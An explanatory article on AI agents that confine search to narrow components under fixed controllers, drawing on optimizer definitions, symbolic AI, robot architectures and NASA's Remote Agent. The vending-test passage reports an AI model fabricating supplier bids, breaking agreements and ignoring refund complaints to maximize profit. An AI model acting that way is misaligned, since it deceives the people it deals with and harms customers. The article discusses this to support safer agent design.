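# AI agents that confine search to narrow components under a fixed controller

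## What does it mean to put search under a controller that does not search?

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions to complete a task, such as restocking a shop, driving a car or repairing software, with little or no human direction. Many agents work partly by search, which means they generate possible answers, compare them and keep a good one. For example, a route finder compares roads and a chess program compares moves. A builder can let search run the whole agent, so that every action comes from comparing possible actions, or confine search to a few parts and let ordinary written rules decide when those parts run and what happens to their answers. Agents that confine search this way appear in symbolic AI, in robotics and among agents built on language models (neural networks trained to produce text). They interest AI safety researchers because a common worry in that field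 is strong search aimed at a badly chosen goal.

### What counts as an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an optimizer. An optimizer is a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. The objective is the score or goal test the search uses to compare options. The possibilities can be outputs, strategies or plans, and planning is search in which each option is a course of action. The algorithm that trains a neural network is also an optimizer, since it searches for numerical settings that improve a score.

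On this definition, a system is an optimizer only if it runs a search, whatever it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. Its designer optimized it by searching through possible tools for holding water in.

The example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, where he credits it to the researcher Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against a rival kind of definition, under which a system optimizes any quantity that would be much lower without the system. His better counterexample is his own liver. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, so under the rival definition his liver optimizes his bank balance, which seems wrong.

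Evan Hubinger argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that whether a system searches internally matters even when the result is the same. Once a model searches a large space by some criterion, he said, a great deal of selection goes into its output, and the criterion becomes an objective of sorts. A bottle cap will not come up with a new way of keeping water in, but a search may well return an option its designer never thought of, provided the option scores well. Whether that option is welcome depends on what the score leaves out.

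The definition leaves some cases unclear. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and Filan, reviewing his own post later, knew of no definition that would let someone tell from a system's mechanism whether it optimizes. This hardly matters for hand-written software, because a programmer can find the loop and the score in the code. It matters more for neural networks, where training may produce learned search, which nobody programmed.

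### A shop that reorders its stock

A search component is a part of an agent that runs an optimizer and returns the result to the rest of the agent. The controller is the part that decides which component runs next, what inputs it gets, and what happens to its output. A controller is fixed if its decisions follow rules set before the run and it does no search during the run.

Take a shop agent that has to buy 100 units of some product. Supplier A sells up to 60 units at $4 each. Supplier B sells up to 80 at $5. Supplier C sells any number at $3, but the owner has not approved C. Three fixed rules make up the controller:

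- When stock falls to 20 units, order enough to bring it back to 120.
- Buy only from approved suppliers.
- Spend no more than $500 on an order.

Stock reaches 20, and the controller calls a solver, a small program that searches for the cheapest basket the rules allow. B can supply at most 80 of the 100 units, so at least 20 must come from A, which can supply at most 60. That leaves 41 possible baskets. With *x* units from A, the cost is 4*x* + 5(100 − *x*), or 500 − *x* dollars, which falls from $480 with 20 units from A to $440 with 60. The solver returns 60 from A and 40 from B, the controller checks the total against the cap, and the order goes out at $440. If the rules allowed C, the solver would return 100 units from C for $300, so the approval rule costs the shop $140 on this order.

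The solver is an optimizer whose code contains its options (the baskets) and its objective (the total cost). Suppose the owner replaces it with one written line: buy 60 from A and the rest from B. The shop places the same order without any search. The orders differ only when something changes. If B cuts its price to $3, the solver switches to 80 from B and 20 from A, which costs $320, while the written line still produces the old order, which costs $360. This is roughly why people use search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, whereas the best chess and Go programs used explicit tree search, because search can work out an action for the particular position.

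The solver could also stop at the first basket under $500 instead of looking for the cheapest. Accepting an option that meets a threshold, rather than looking for the best, is called satisficing, a word the economist Herbert Simon coined from "satisfy" and "suffice". All 41 baskets are under $500, so a satisficing solver might choose one that costs $480.

Working systems already split ordering along these lines. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026), a language model questions a small-business owner and fills in a table of costs, delivery times and demand. Conventional algorithms then compute the ordering policy, and the language model explains the result to the owner. One of the available policies is the standard "(s,S)" rule, which has the same form as the shop's first rule. When stock falls to level s, the business orders enough to bring it back up to level S.

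An agent whose only instruction is to keep the shelves full at the least cost buys from C, but its options go beyond the choice of supplier. It can also haggle, delay payment, cancel an order it has promised to take, or invent a competing offer, and its instruction gives it no reason to avoid any of these if they save money.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, managing stock, orders, prices and supplier negotiations, and is scored on the money it holds at the end. Andon Labs ran a competitive version in which each model was told to make more money than the others. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record mean balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that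 should have led to refunds. The run did not include a fixed controller, so it does not show how much one would have helped. Restricting the agent to a list of approved suppliers would not have helped the customers waiting on refunds, but a component that could return only order quantities could not have sent anyone a fabricated bid.

### Six ways to be narrow

That last point is about the form of an answer, one of six places where a designer can restrict a search component, and the shop's solver is restricted in all six.

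1. Its objective. The solver scores the cost of one basket. Next month's sales and the owner's yearly profit do not enter into it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report that pictures advanced AI as a collection of task-specific services, argues that strong optimization tends to reduce risk when the objective has bounds in space, time and scope and also charges for resources and side effects.
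2. The options it may consider. Baskets that include C are not among the solver's options. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a search finds the best of what its templates, tools and limits let it reach, which need not be the best there is. There the point is a caution against overclaiming, but a designer can exploit it on purpose.
3. How far ahead it looks. The solver plans one order. If it planned four weekly orders with the same 41 baskets each week, it would face 41⁴ combinations, about 2.8 million. *Global Continuous Optimization with Error Bound and Fast Convergence* (2016) notes the same exponential growth for tree search over action sequences.
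4. Its computing budget. The controller can stop the solver after a second, or after a thousand baskets. With language models, the budget is often a number of calls. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) draws a line between workflows, where written code fixes how many calls a task gets, and more autonomous designs, where a model determines the number.
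5. The form of its output. The solver returns two whole numbers, one for A and one for B.
6. Whether it may act or only propose. The solver never contacts a supplier. The controller places the order, after a guard (a fixed check that can allow, block or change an action) has compared the total with the cap. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) describes the same boundary for language models: the model proposes, a verifier checks, and the system then commits the action or rejects it.

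Among these restrictions, the set of options excludes C, as does the output format, which has no slot for it. A guard would also reject the order if it checked the supplier's name. Cutting the computing budget makes the search less effective without steering it toward safer options, and almost any budget would be enough to find C's $300 offer. A short horizon does not exclude C either.

Restrictions of the last sort also don't depend on understanding the component. Drexler observes that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. If the solver never receives customers' addresses, it cannot leak them, and the same is true if someone replaces it with a neural network that nobody can interpret.

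### The reverse design

A fixed controller here calls components that search. This arrangement is easy to confuse with the reverse, in which an outer search loop calls components that do not search, because both combine search with simple parts.

*Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (Yang, Baxi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for better stock-ordering rules. In its outer loop, a language model writes new forms of ordering rule, a solver tunes the numbers in each, and a simulation measures the cost. The best rules go back to the language model, which writes the next batch. Each rule is a plain formula that turns stock levels into an order quantity. Over 30 test problems, the average saving relative to a well-tuned standard rule grew from 17.5% after one round to 30.0% after ten. Once a shop installs the winning formula, the formula does no searching, although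 a search produced it. While the loop is running, however, a search for lower cost controls the process, and the simplicity of each formula does nothing to restrain it. If the loop could change the list of approved suppliers and were scored only on cost, it would add supplier C.

Software agents show how little code can separate the two designs. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source of 13 open-source coding agents. In one of them, Moatless Tools, a component makes a single call to a language model and carries out the actions that come back. A plain loop can call this component again and again. So can a tree search, which tries different branches, scores them and directs further effort to the promising ones. The component's code is identical in both cases, so inspecting it would not reveal whether the agent as a whole searches. (The plain loop is not a fixed controller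 in the full sense, because the language model still chooses each next action.)

The model can also run the outer search. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* that in most systems that use language models to improve prompts or programs, hand-written code decides which candidate to develop, what to test and how to allocate the budget, while the model only suggests edits. They gave all those decisions to the model. Across 14 tasks, the model-run search was competitive with specialized systems and mostly better. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of software tasks, its prompts led to a 53.3% success rate, compared with 42.2% for a leading hand-written search procedure. Results like this give builders a reason to hand control to the model, whatever they think about safety.

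### Safety, cost and the whole agent

The shop example doesn't settle whether an agent with confined search is safer, because the shop has only three suppliers and its owner knew which one to exclude. Even there, none of the three rules covers what to do at 113 units, when the cheapest allowed basket costs $505 and exceeds the cap. A controller's coverage is the share of situations for which it has a rule, and a real agent meets many situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

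Here the restriction cost $140 an order, which is easy to calculate because C's price is known. Measurements from real systems are mixed. Duan and colleagues found that costs were 32.1% lower with their split system than when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made the ordering decisions itself. Giving GPT-4o the true figures did not help, so its weakness lay in the calculation. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,320 ordering problems, many with shifting demand or lost shipments. They found that combining the model with a fixed ordering formula worked better than using either alone, and worked best when the model could overrule the formula. On their scale, the formula alone scored 0.445 and the model alone 0.494. The score was 0.501 when the model estimated demand and the formula made the final decision, and 0.538 when the formula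 only recommended an order and the model could overrule it.

Restricting each component may not restrict the whole system. Suppose the shop gains a component that ranks suppliers by price, and a rule that adds the top-ranked supplier to the approved list. The new component ranks C first, the rule adds C to the list, and the solver buys 100 units from C for $300. Every component has stayed within its limits, but the approval rule no longer provides any protection. Drexler thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system of services must behave like one goal-pursuing agent. But he accepts that combinations of services could implement such an agent, and he calls its unintended emergence "a real concern".

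The definition itself is also open to doubt. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* separates selection, which tries many options and outputs one, from control, which gets a single path through the world and has to steer as it goes. A thermostat controls without selecting. A guided missile may do so too, steering by formula toward a small moving target, while a chess program controls by running a search inside. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. Demski objects that this leaves out systems far more capable than a bottle cap, and he thinks things become agent-like somewhere before explicit search appears. If he is right, a controller that does not search could still push the world quite hard in one direction.

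## How did symbolic AI programs confine search to chosen steps?

A symbolic AI program works on explicit facts and rules that a person can read. It can use a planner to search for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal, or follow a script that lists the actions beforehand. Planners can cope with situations nobody foresaw, but the search soon takes a lot of computation. Parr and Russell wrote in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (1997) that ordinary planners could handle plans of tens of steps, while planners that follow a written breakdown of the task could handle tens of thousands. A script needs no search, but it fails when something happens that its author didn't anticipate.

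In several designs from the 1980s and 1990s, the programmer writes part of the behavior and some kind of search fills in the rest. The designs differ a good deal in what triggers the search.

### A search operator that the programmer places

Golog (short for "alGOl in LOGic") is a programming language for robots and software agents that lets programmers leave some choices open. Its interpreter uses a description of each action's requirements and effects to search for choices that let the program run to its end. The more choices a program leaves open, the more search it needs, and running one with many open choices is close to solving a planning problem.

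The original interpreter had to find a complete run before the agent took any action. In the program `(a | b); Δ; p?`, the agent does a or b, then carries out Δ, a very large program with no choices in it, and finally tests whether p holds. The only choice is between a and b, but the interpreter had to work through all of Δ to make it.

In 1999 De Giacomo and Levesque reversed the default in *An Incremental Interpreter for High-Level Programs with Sensing*. In their approach, which became the language IndiGolog, the agent carries out each action as soon as the interpreter selects it, and the interpreter makes open choices at random. The interpreter searches only when code is inside the search operator, written Σ. It then looks ahead for a way to finish that code successfully before the agent takes the first step.

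They write the same program in three ways, with a quick local test r added after the choice:

1. `Σ[(a | b); r?]; Δ; p?` searches only for an action that makes r true. The agent does that action and goes straight on to Δ.
2. `(a | b); r?; Δ; p?` has no Σ. The agent does a or b at random and only then finds out whether r holds.
3. `Σ[(a | b); r?; Δ; p?]` looks ahead through the whole program before the agent does either.

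De Giacomo and Levesque mention someone who has to choose a travel agent now and pick up a car at an airport in Amsterdam in a month. Let a be booking with agency A and b be booking with agency B. The local test r is that the ticket is within budget, Δ is everything that happens during the month, and p is having the car. Suppose both tickets are within budget, but A's flight lands after the car desk has closed. Version 3 finds this out before booking, so it books B. Version 1 may book either, because both pass r. Version 2 may also book either, and it could have booked an over-budget ticket if there had been one. But if Δ takes 10,000 steps, version 3 may have to simulate about 20,000 steps before booking anything, while version 1 simulates one or two bookings.

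If version 1 books A, the problem appears only when p fails a month later, and the program then fails. The interpreter cannot go back and try B, because the booking and everything after it have already happened in the world. Because the programmer moved Δ and p outside Σ, the interpreter cannot detect a bad first choice before carrying it out.

De Giacomo and Levesque leave the programmer to choose a suitable local test. They think the approach is worthwhile because routine choices rarely have distant consequences. But they consider it an open problem to specify formally what an agent would need to know to quickly confirm that an action is a usable first step toward a difficult, distant goal. Σ therefore lets programmers limit search precisely but doesn't help them decide where to limit it.

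De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, in *IndiGolog*, a later account of the language, give a rule for Σ that amounts to this:

(Σ(δ), s) → (Σ(δ′), s′) if and only if (δ, s) → (δ′, s′) and (δ′, s′) ⇓

The arrow means that program δ, in situation s, can take a single step that leads to situation s′ and leaves δ′ still to run. The sign ⇓ means that δ′ has at least one way to run from s′ to a successful end. So Σ(δ) may take a step exactly when δ alone could take it and the rest of δ can still succeed. Σ also appears around the remainder δ′, so the same condition applies to each later step until the block ends.

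Σ is therefore an optimizer with a yes-or-no objective. It satisfices, accepting any run that ends successfully. A programmer who wants the best run has to write the program so that it finds that run first. In one example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a program plans a robot's delivery route by trying to serve every client within distance 0, then 1, then 2, and so on, so the first route it finds is also the shortest.

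Sensing makes lookahead harder because the rule requires only that a successful run exist, and the agent may not know which run that is. De Giacomo and colleagues give a program in which the agent first does either a or a sensing action that reveals whether P is true, and then does b if P is true and c if it is false. Σ permits a because one of the two branches will work afterwards, but the agent then gets stuck because it doesn't know which one. With the 1999 interpreter, the programmer must put a sensing action before any test that needs one. During a search, the interpreter also requires the program to succeed for both possible results of every future reading, so ten readings in a row can produce 1,024 cases. A narrow Σ avoids most of this, because the agent commits to a or b on local grounds, reads the sensor, and follows only the branch that applies.

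Events can also invalidate a plan after the search has found it. The later implementation stores the run it found and follows it without further reasoning as long as the situation matches the expected one. If the situation differs, the implementation searches again from the agent's current situation.

The same account includes a player for the Wumpus World, a toy game in which an agent looks for gold in a dungeon that also holds a monster. Three written rules control the player, in order of priority:

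- If the monster is alive and in line with the agent, shoot it.
- If there is gold here, pick it up.
- Otherwise sense the surroundings, then explore, or leave if already carrying the gold.

The shooting routine is a Σ block, which searches for a series of turns that leaves the agent facing the monster. The agent then fires. None of the three rules contains a Σ, so a fixed controller decides when this narrow search runs. But the language doesn't limit how broad a Σ search can be. De Giacomo and Levesque point out that a one-line loop, "until the goal holds, do any acceptable action", amounts to a complete planner once an interpreter searches over it.

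Σ settles whether a block can finish. That is not enough when actions have uncertain results and the programmer cares how well things go. Soutchanski, in *An On-line Decision-Theoretic Golog Interpreter*, worked with a version of Golog that looks for the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy says what to do after each possible result. His operator *optimize* limits how much of the program this calculation covers. For `optimize(δ₁); δ₂`, the interpreter computes the best policy for δ₁ alone. The agent does the first action and checks what happened, and the interpreter then applies *optimize* again to whatever remains of δ₁. It considers δ₂ only once δ₁ has finished. (A second operator, *local*, restricts the search for one action only, after which the search can spread into δ₂.)

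Soutchanski tried the *optimize* operator on an office robot and reports that it helped the robot compute partial policies in real time, though he gives no figures. Much as with a local test, the risk is that the best way to complete the first task, δ₁, may leave the robot badly placed for the second, δ₂. He proposes the operator for cases where the second task does not depend on how the robot completed the first.

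### Agents with a library of plans

Another family of agents, called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, does not use lookahead. Programmers write a library of abstract plans, each with conditions for when it applies. When a goal comes up, the agent starts on a plan whose conditions hold and chooses plans for the subgoals as it reaches them. Because it waits to make these choices, it is less likely to act on outdated information. De Giacomo and colleagues consider BDI programming languages well suited to near-real-time work, such as air traffic control and monitoring the space shuttle.

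The agent does not check whether it can complete the plan it has picked. Its designers rely on well-written conditions and a built-in mechanism that tries another plan when one fails. De Giacomo and colleagues accept that this works if the library has a good plan for every goal and contingency, but say there are often too many goals and contingencies to cover in practice. Trying another plan also may not help if the agent cannot undo what it has done, for example if the first plan has used up the budget.

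They conclude that some lookahead is still worth having if the programmer can control it. The languages CANPlan and CanPlan2 add lookahead to a BDI agent. The programmer marks where the agent should plan ahead, and elsewhere it picks plans as before. The added planner is hierarchical, meaning it works from written recipes for breaking a task into subtasks. It can find a combination of recipes that will work where another would fail, but it cannot add a step that no recipe contains.

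### Choice points for a learner to fill

In Parr and Russell's method, a programmer fixes everything about an agent's behavior except certain choices, and leaves those to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward. The programmer writes a hierarchy of small machines, each built from four kinds of state. An action state does something in the world, a call state runs another machine, a stop state returns to the machine that called, and a choice state offers a fixed list of next states. Dietterich explains in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* that programmers use choice states where they do not know what the agent should do.

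Their test was a simulated robot crossing a map of corridors with about 3,600 states. The top machine chooses one of four directions. A second layer moves the robot along the corridor and, at each obstacle, chooses among four strategies. Two of these follow the wall, which is quick but fails at obstacles that curve inward. The other two back away first, which gets around any obstacle on this map but can waste time. A third layer turns the chosen strategy into single moves. (The authors compare this structure to the layered controllers that Rodney Brooks built for robots.)

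The learner updates its estimates only when the robot reaches a choice state:

Q(c, k) ← Q(c, k) + α[r + βV(c′) − Q(c, k)]

Here c is the previous choice point (the state of the world together with the state of the machine), k is the option taken there, and Q(c, k) is the estimated value of taking it. r is the reward collected since then, V(c′) is the estimated value of the new choice point, β discounts later rewards, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Actions between choice points need no decisions, so the learner has a much smaller problem to solve.

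Ordinary reinforcement learning needed 9,000,000 steps to reach the level that the restricted learner reached in 270,000, and it had still not caught up with the restricted learner after 20,000,000. When the program had a full model of the map, it could calculate a policy without trial and error, which took 185 seconds with the machines and 4,544 without. Preparing the restricted problem took another 866 seconds, but the total was still less than a quarter of the time needed without the machines. These results come from one map, and the programmers knew its obstacles when they wrote the strategies. Parr and Russell say that the speedup reflects the knowledge they put in.

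They also prove that the learner converges to the best policy among those the machines allow. A machine that says "repeatedly choose right or down" rules out every route that goes up or left. If the goal lies behind a wall that the robot can pass only by going up one square, the robot cannot learn to reach it. One later refinement, Bai and Russell's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* (2017), gives an algorithm that automatically finds the steps in which one machine calls another and nothing in the world changes.

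### Search that starts when the rules run out

A programmer using Σ, planning calls or choice states decides in advance where search may happen. Soar, a general architecture for AI agents (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987), instead starts a search whenever the agent's knowledge doesn't determine what to do next.

Soar treats every task as movement through a problem space, a set of states with operators that lead from one to another. Its long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. At the start of each decision cycle, all rules whose conditions hold fire in parallel. Some propose operators, and others add preferences, for instance that one operator is better than another, that two are equally good, or that Soar should reject a third. When no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure, which contains no knowledge of any task, takes the acceptable operators and removes any that a rule has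 rejected or ranked worse than another. If one is left, the procedure selects it. If several are left and the rules count them as equally good, it normally picks one at random.

When the preferences do not settle the matter, Soar has reached an impasse. There are four kinds:

- In a tie, several options remain and no rule separates them.
- In a conflict, the rules rank each of two options above the other.
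- In a rejection, the rules have rejected the current choice and no other option remains.
- In a no-change impasse, the cycle ends with everything as it was, often because no rule says how to carry out the selected operator.

Soar responds by creating a subgoal (called a substate in later versions), where the same decision cycle works on the impasse. Any kind of knowledge can resolve it. If there is none, Soar defaults to lookahead for a tie. It tries each option on an internal copy of the state, scores the result and turns the scores into preferences. Once these are enough to decide, Soar removes the subgoal and continues the original task.

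Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom illustrate this with the eight-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board with one empty square. In their starting position, three tiles can move. A move scores 1 if it puts its tile in the right place, −1 if it takes a tile out of the right place, and 0 otherwise. Moving the 6 down scores 1, and each of the other two moves scores −1. Soar therefore moves the 6 and repeats the process from the new position. The resulting moves follow steepest-ascent hill climbing, a standard search method that always takes the best-scoring next step. Soar does this without a programmed hill-climbing procedure, using only rules for how to score a position and a rule that a higher score is better.

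Hill climbing is one of the "weak methods", general search methods that need little knowledge of the task. *A Universal Weak Method* (Laird and Newell, 1983) proposed a single way of organizing knowledge that would produce whichever of these methods suited the knowledge available. Soar works this way. If it can recognize a finished puzzle but has no score for unfinished ones, it searches depth-first, following one line of moves as far as it goes before trying another. Knowledge that an opponent makes every other move produces minimax, the classic method for two-player games. Looking ahead to a limited depth takes two rules, one about scores and one about depth, and each has a sensible effect on its own. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom list about thirty methods obtained from various versions of Soar, a few of them on only one task.

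This is elegant, but it makes Soar's searches hard to inspect. The rules contain no minimax routine, and adding one rule about the task can change which search the agent performs.

The rules also determine how much Soar searches. One test used a Soar version of part of R1, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers. With no advice about which operators to prefer, it took 1,731 decision cycles on one small order. Adding two rules of advice reduced this to 243, and adding eight more reduced it to 150. Soar can also write such rules itself through chunking, which stores the result of a subgoal as a new rule so that a similar situation causes no impasse next time. With chunking switched on, the version without advice took 485 cycles on the order, and 7 when it repeated the same order.

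The drop to 7 is for an order that Soar had just completed. In a larger trial on 15 orders, what Soar learned from one order had little effect on the others, and the effect was sometimes harmful because overly general rules sent it down wrong paths. Chunking also preserves any flaw in the scoring. Because chunking adds rules during the run, Soar as a whole is not a fixed controller, although its decision procedure never changes. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) still describes the architecture as fixed building blocks, and the agent's knowledge as something it learns and applies. Soar also does not confine search to its subgoals. When it has few rules to guide it, the main task is itself a wandering search through the problem space, so the system can work toward a goal even though its decision procedure has none.

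### Who starts the search, and what failure costs

| Design | What starts a search | What it may decide | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiGolog | The program reaches a Σ block | The open choices inside the block | With no successful run in sight, the block takes no step. If a test outside the block fails later, the program fails and its actions stand |
| Plan-library agents | Nothing in the basic design, or a planning call that the programmer wrote | Which written plans to combine | Without lookahead, the agent discovers the failure while acting and tries another plan |
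| Hierarchies of machines | The learner reaches a choice state | Which listed option to take | A poor choice costs reward and lowers its estimate. If no listed option works, learning cannot help |
| Soar | An impasse | Whatever would settle the impasse | Default rules treat tied options as equal, so Soar picks at random. A dead end in the main task stops it |

A Σ around one choice and a local test limits both the options the search may choose from and how far ahead it looks. A hierarchy of machines limits only the options. At each choice state, the learner still compares expected reward through the end of the task, so it takes account of a goal many corridors away even when choosing between following a wall and backing off. This protects it from the Amsterdam mistake, as long as one of the listed options is good.

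The approaches also differ in when the agent discovers a failure. A Σ search that fails before its first step has wasted only computing time. An agent that picks library plans without lookahead, or a learner that explores outside a simulation, discovers a mistake from its consequences.

The evidence on efficiency is good. Parr and Russell ran the same task with and without their restrictions, and the experiments with R1 varied the number of rules while keeping the order the same. For IndiGolog, De Giacomo and Levesque offer proofs instead of measurements. They show that their interpreter follows the rule for Σ correctly, provided the agent has already sensed whatever each test depends on. None of these experiments measured how often programmers put the boundary in the wrong place. Programmers who use Σ, plan libraries or hierarchies of machines have to foresee where written instructions will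 not be enough. Soar does not require that foresight, but it therefore tends to search most in the situations its programmers prepared for least.

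## How do robots and vehicles combine planners with fixed controllers?

A moving robot often can't put its task aside to search, as Soar can when its rules run out, because someone may step in front of it while it is still working out a route. Until the mid-1980s, most mobile robots nonetheless followed a scheme called sense-plan-act, in which the robot built a model of the world from its sensors, planned with the model and then carried out the plan. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two ways this went wrong. The world could change during planning, leaving the plan out of date before the robot began to follow it. And if one step had an unexpected result, the robot might carry out the later steps in the wrong situation.

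### Reflexes without a plan

Rodney Brooks dropped the planner. In his subsumption architecture, a robot consists of layers that each connect sensors to motors and produce some behavior of their own. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, which otherwise keeps running. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes three layers in his first robot, Allen:

- The avoiding layer treats every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, stronger the closer the obstacle is, and moves the robot in the direction of the combined push. A separate reflex stops the robot if something is right in front of it.
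- The wandering layer picks a random heading every ten seconds or so and adds it to the pushes.
- The exploring layer uses the sonar to look for distant places and replaces the random heading with one toward them.

The exploring layer doesn't fully control where Allen goes, because avoiding obstacles still bends the robot's path, so the layer measures how far Allen has traveled and corrects the heading. To an observer, Allen seems to be trying to get somewhere, although no part of it makes a plan. Brooks's toy cars Tom and Jerry similarly followed moving objects at a slight distance, because one layer pulled the car toward the target and another stopped it before a collision. Their program fit on a chip with 256 logic gates.

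The approach worked well for moving around without collisions, but it was hard to extend. The most capable robot built this way, Herbert, fetched soda cans, but Gat found no record of it completing a retrieval without a flaw. He quotes critics who found that higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change could mean redesigning everything. In two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, higher layers gave advice to lower ones instead of overriding them. These robots ran dozens of trials without failing, though on easier tasks than Herbert's, and changing their task meant rewriting the program.

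### A planner that waits to be asked

Around 1990, at least three research groups independently brought the planner back and added a layer between it and the reactive controller. Gat traces the earliest description of this three-layer architecture to James Firby's 1989 thesis.

The bottom layer runs feedback loops, such as following a wall or passing through a doorway. Each loop has to finish its calculation within a short, fixed time and has to notice when it has failed. The middle layer, the sequencer, chooses which loop runs and with what settings. It follows conditional instructions and remembers what has happened so far. The planner does the slow work, which usually means search. (Gat's own name for the bottom layer is "the controller", but in the sense used here the controller is the sequencer.)

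Gat says the sequencer should not normally search, because if it took too long over a decision, the situation would change before it finished. He adds that even the bottom layer could contain a planner if the planner were fast enough or the environment slow enough. In 1998 nobody had built a planner that fast for realistic settings. The case for confining search was therefore an engineering one. Faster computers weaken it, so a builder who wants the restriction for safety needs a separate reason to keep it.

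Versions of the architecture differ in whether the planner or the sequencer is in charge. In 3T, the planner writes plans and the sequencer carries them out. In Gat's own version, ATLANTIS, the sequencer runs the robot and sends the planner specific queries. Gat attributes the difference to the programming languages. Firby's language, which 3T used, could serve as a format for a planner's output, whereas Gat had designed his for the convenience of human programmers. The ATLANTIS arrangement also suits a slow planner, because the sequencer can keep the robot working while it waits and ignore a result that arrives too late. The robot may switch feedback loops several times during that wait. The ATLANTIS sequencer can also request a complete plan and execute it.

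### Fetching something past a closed door

Suppose a robot of the ATLANTIS kind has to fetch a coffeepot from a kitchen with two doors.

1. The sequencer asks the planner for a route. The planner searches the map and returns a 20-meter route through the near door.
2. The sequencer switches on wall-following and, at the kitchen, the loop for passing through doorways.
3. The door is shut. The feedback layer detects an obstacle and stops the robot, and the doorway loop reports failure.
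4. The sequencer's instructions for this case are to wait 30 seconds and try once more. The door is still shut, so the sequencer records it as closed and asks for a route that avoids it.
5. The planner returns a 45-meter route through the far door, and the robot takes it. If there were no such route, the sequencer would bring the robot back and report the failure.

The planner can only choose routes on the map, so it cannot propose forcing the door. If a designer let it treat "push the door open" as a step that counts as 5 meters of travel, the pushing route would count as 25 meters and the detour as 45, so the planner would return the pushing route. Only the sequencer's rules and the stop reflex could then prevent the robot from shoving a door someone may be standing behind.

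A robot called Alfred did something similar at a 1993 contest. In one event, it had to leave an office through a door that could be in any of three places and opened only after a minute or more. Alfred headed for each place in turn and moved on when a time limit ran out, which required no planning. In the other event, it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. The sequencer followed walls and recorded the turns, while the planner compared them with a map to locate the robot and then found routes. Both searches were exhaustive, which was practical because the maze was small. Alfred came second in the first event and was the only robot to finish the other. One person wrote all the contest code in three days. Gat believes the sequencer makes complex tasks possible with "trivial and uninteresting" planning algorithms, although one contest is weak evidence for that.

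### Behavior trees

Many robot programmers now write the sequencer as a behavior tree, a form that came from video games. The leaves of the tree are actions and tests. Many times a second, the program runs through the tree from the root, and each part it reaches reports success, failure or "still running". A *sequence* node runs its children in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. A *fallback* node tries its children in order until one succeeds. The kitchen task could look like this:

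```
Fallback
  Sequence: go to near door → pass through → reach coffeepot
  Sequence: ask planner for another route → follow it → reach coffeepot
  Return to start and report failure
```

Nav2, a widely used navigation package for robots, runs a planner under a fixed behavior tree. The standard tree repeatedly calls the planner for a path and has another component follow it. If that fails, the tree runs predefined remedies such as clearing the obstacle map, turning in place, waiting and backing up.

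Programmers like behavior trees because they can move or reuse a branch without rewriting its neighbors, which was difficult with subsumption. But a tree does not limit how much the agent searches, because any leaf can call a planner of any size. It also has no branch for a situation its author didn't think of.

### A planner in charge of a spacecraft

In May 1999 NASA gave an AI agent called Remote Agent control of a working spacecraft, Deep Space 1. Operators sent it goals, such as running the engine for at most 12 hours, instead of timed commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the planner as a backtracking search, which extends an unfinished plan step by step and goes back when it reaches a dead end. An executive requested the plans and turned them into commands, and a diagnosis program worked out which parts of the spacecraft had failed.

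The executive handled faults much as the sequencer handled the closed door. It could try another method or request a repair from the diagnosis program. If it still couldn't continue, it abandoned the plan, tried to put the spacecraft in a safe state and requested a new plan. In one test, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on, and the planner produced a new plan that left the camera running. Bernard and colleagues say the executive used models of the spacecraft to build its own command procedures, so it was not a strictly fixed controller.

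*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that an anomaly ended the main two-day run after Remote Agent had met about 70% of its test objectives. The cause was a timing error in the executive, not the planner. The team put together a six-hour run that met the remaining objectives a little over two days later. The objectives were to demonstrate abilities such as replanning after a failure or rejecting a goal that could not be met, and all the spacecraft faults were simulated. The experiment therefore showed that the design could run a spacecraft, but did not compare the design with ordinary scripted control or measure how often it would fail.

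Spacecraft engineers worried about Remote Agent's planner because it could write command sequences nobody had tested. On one of the most realistic test systems, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks, so they ran most tests on simpler simulators. They also placed a small program between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software to carry every message between them. When ground controllers ended the experiment, this program cut Remote Agent off at once. Nayak and colleagues say this helped convince the project that operators could easily take back control.

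### A simple controller above a complex one

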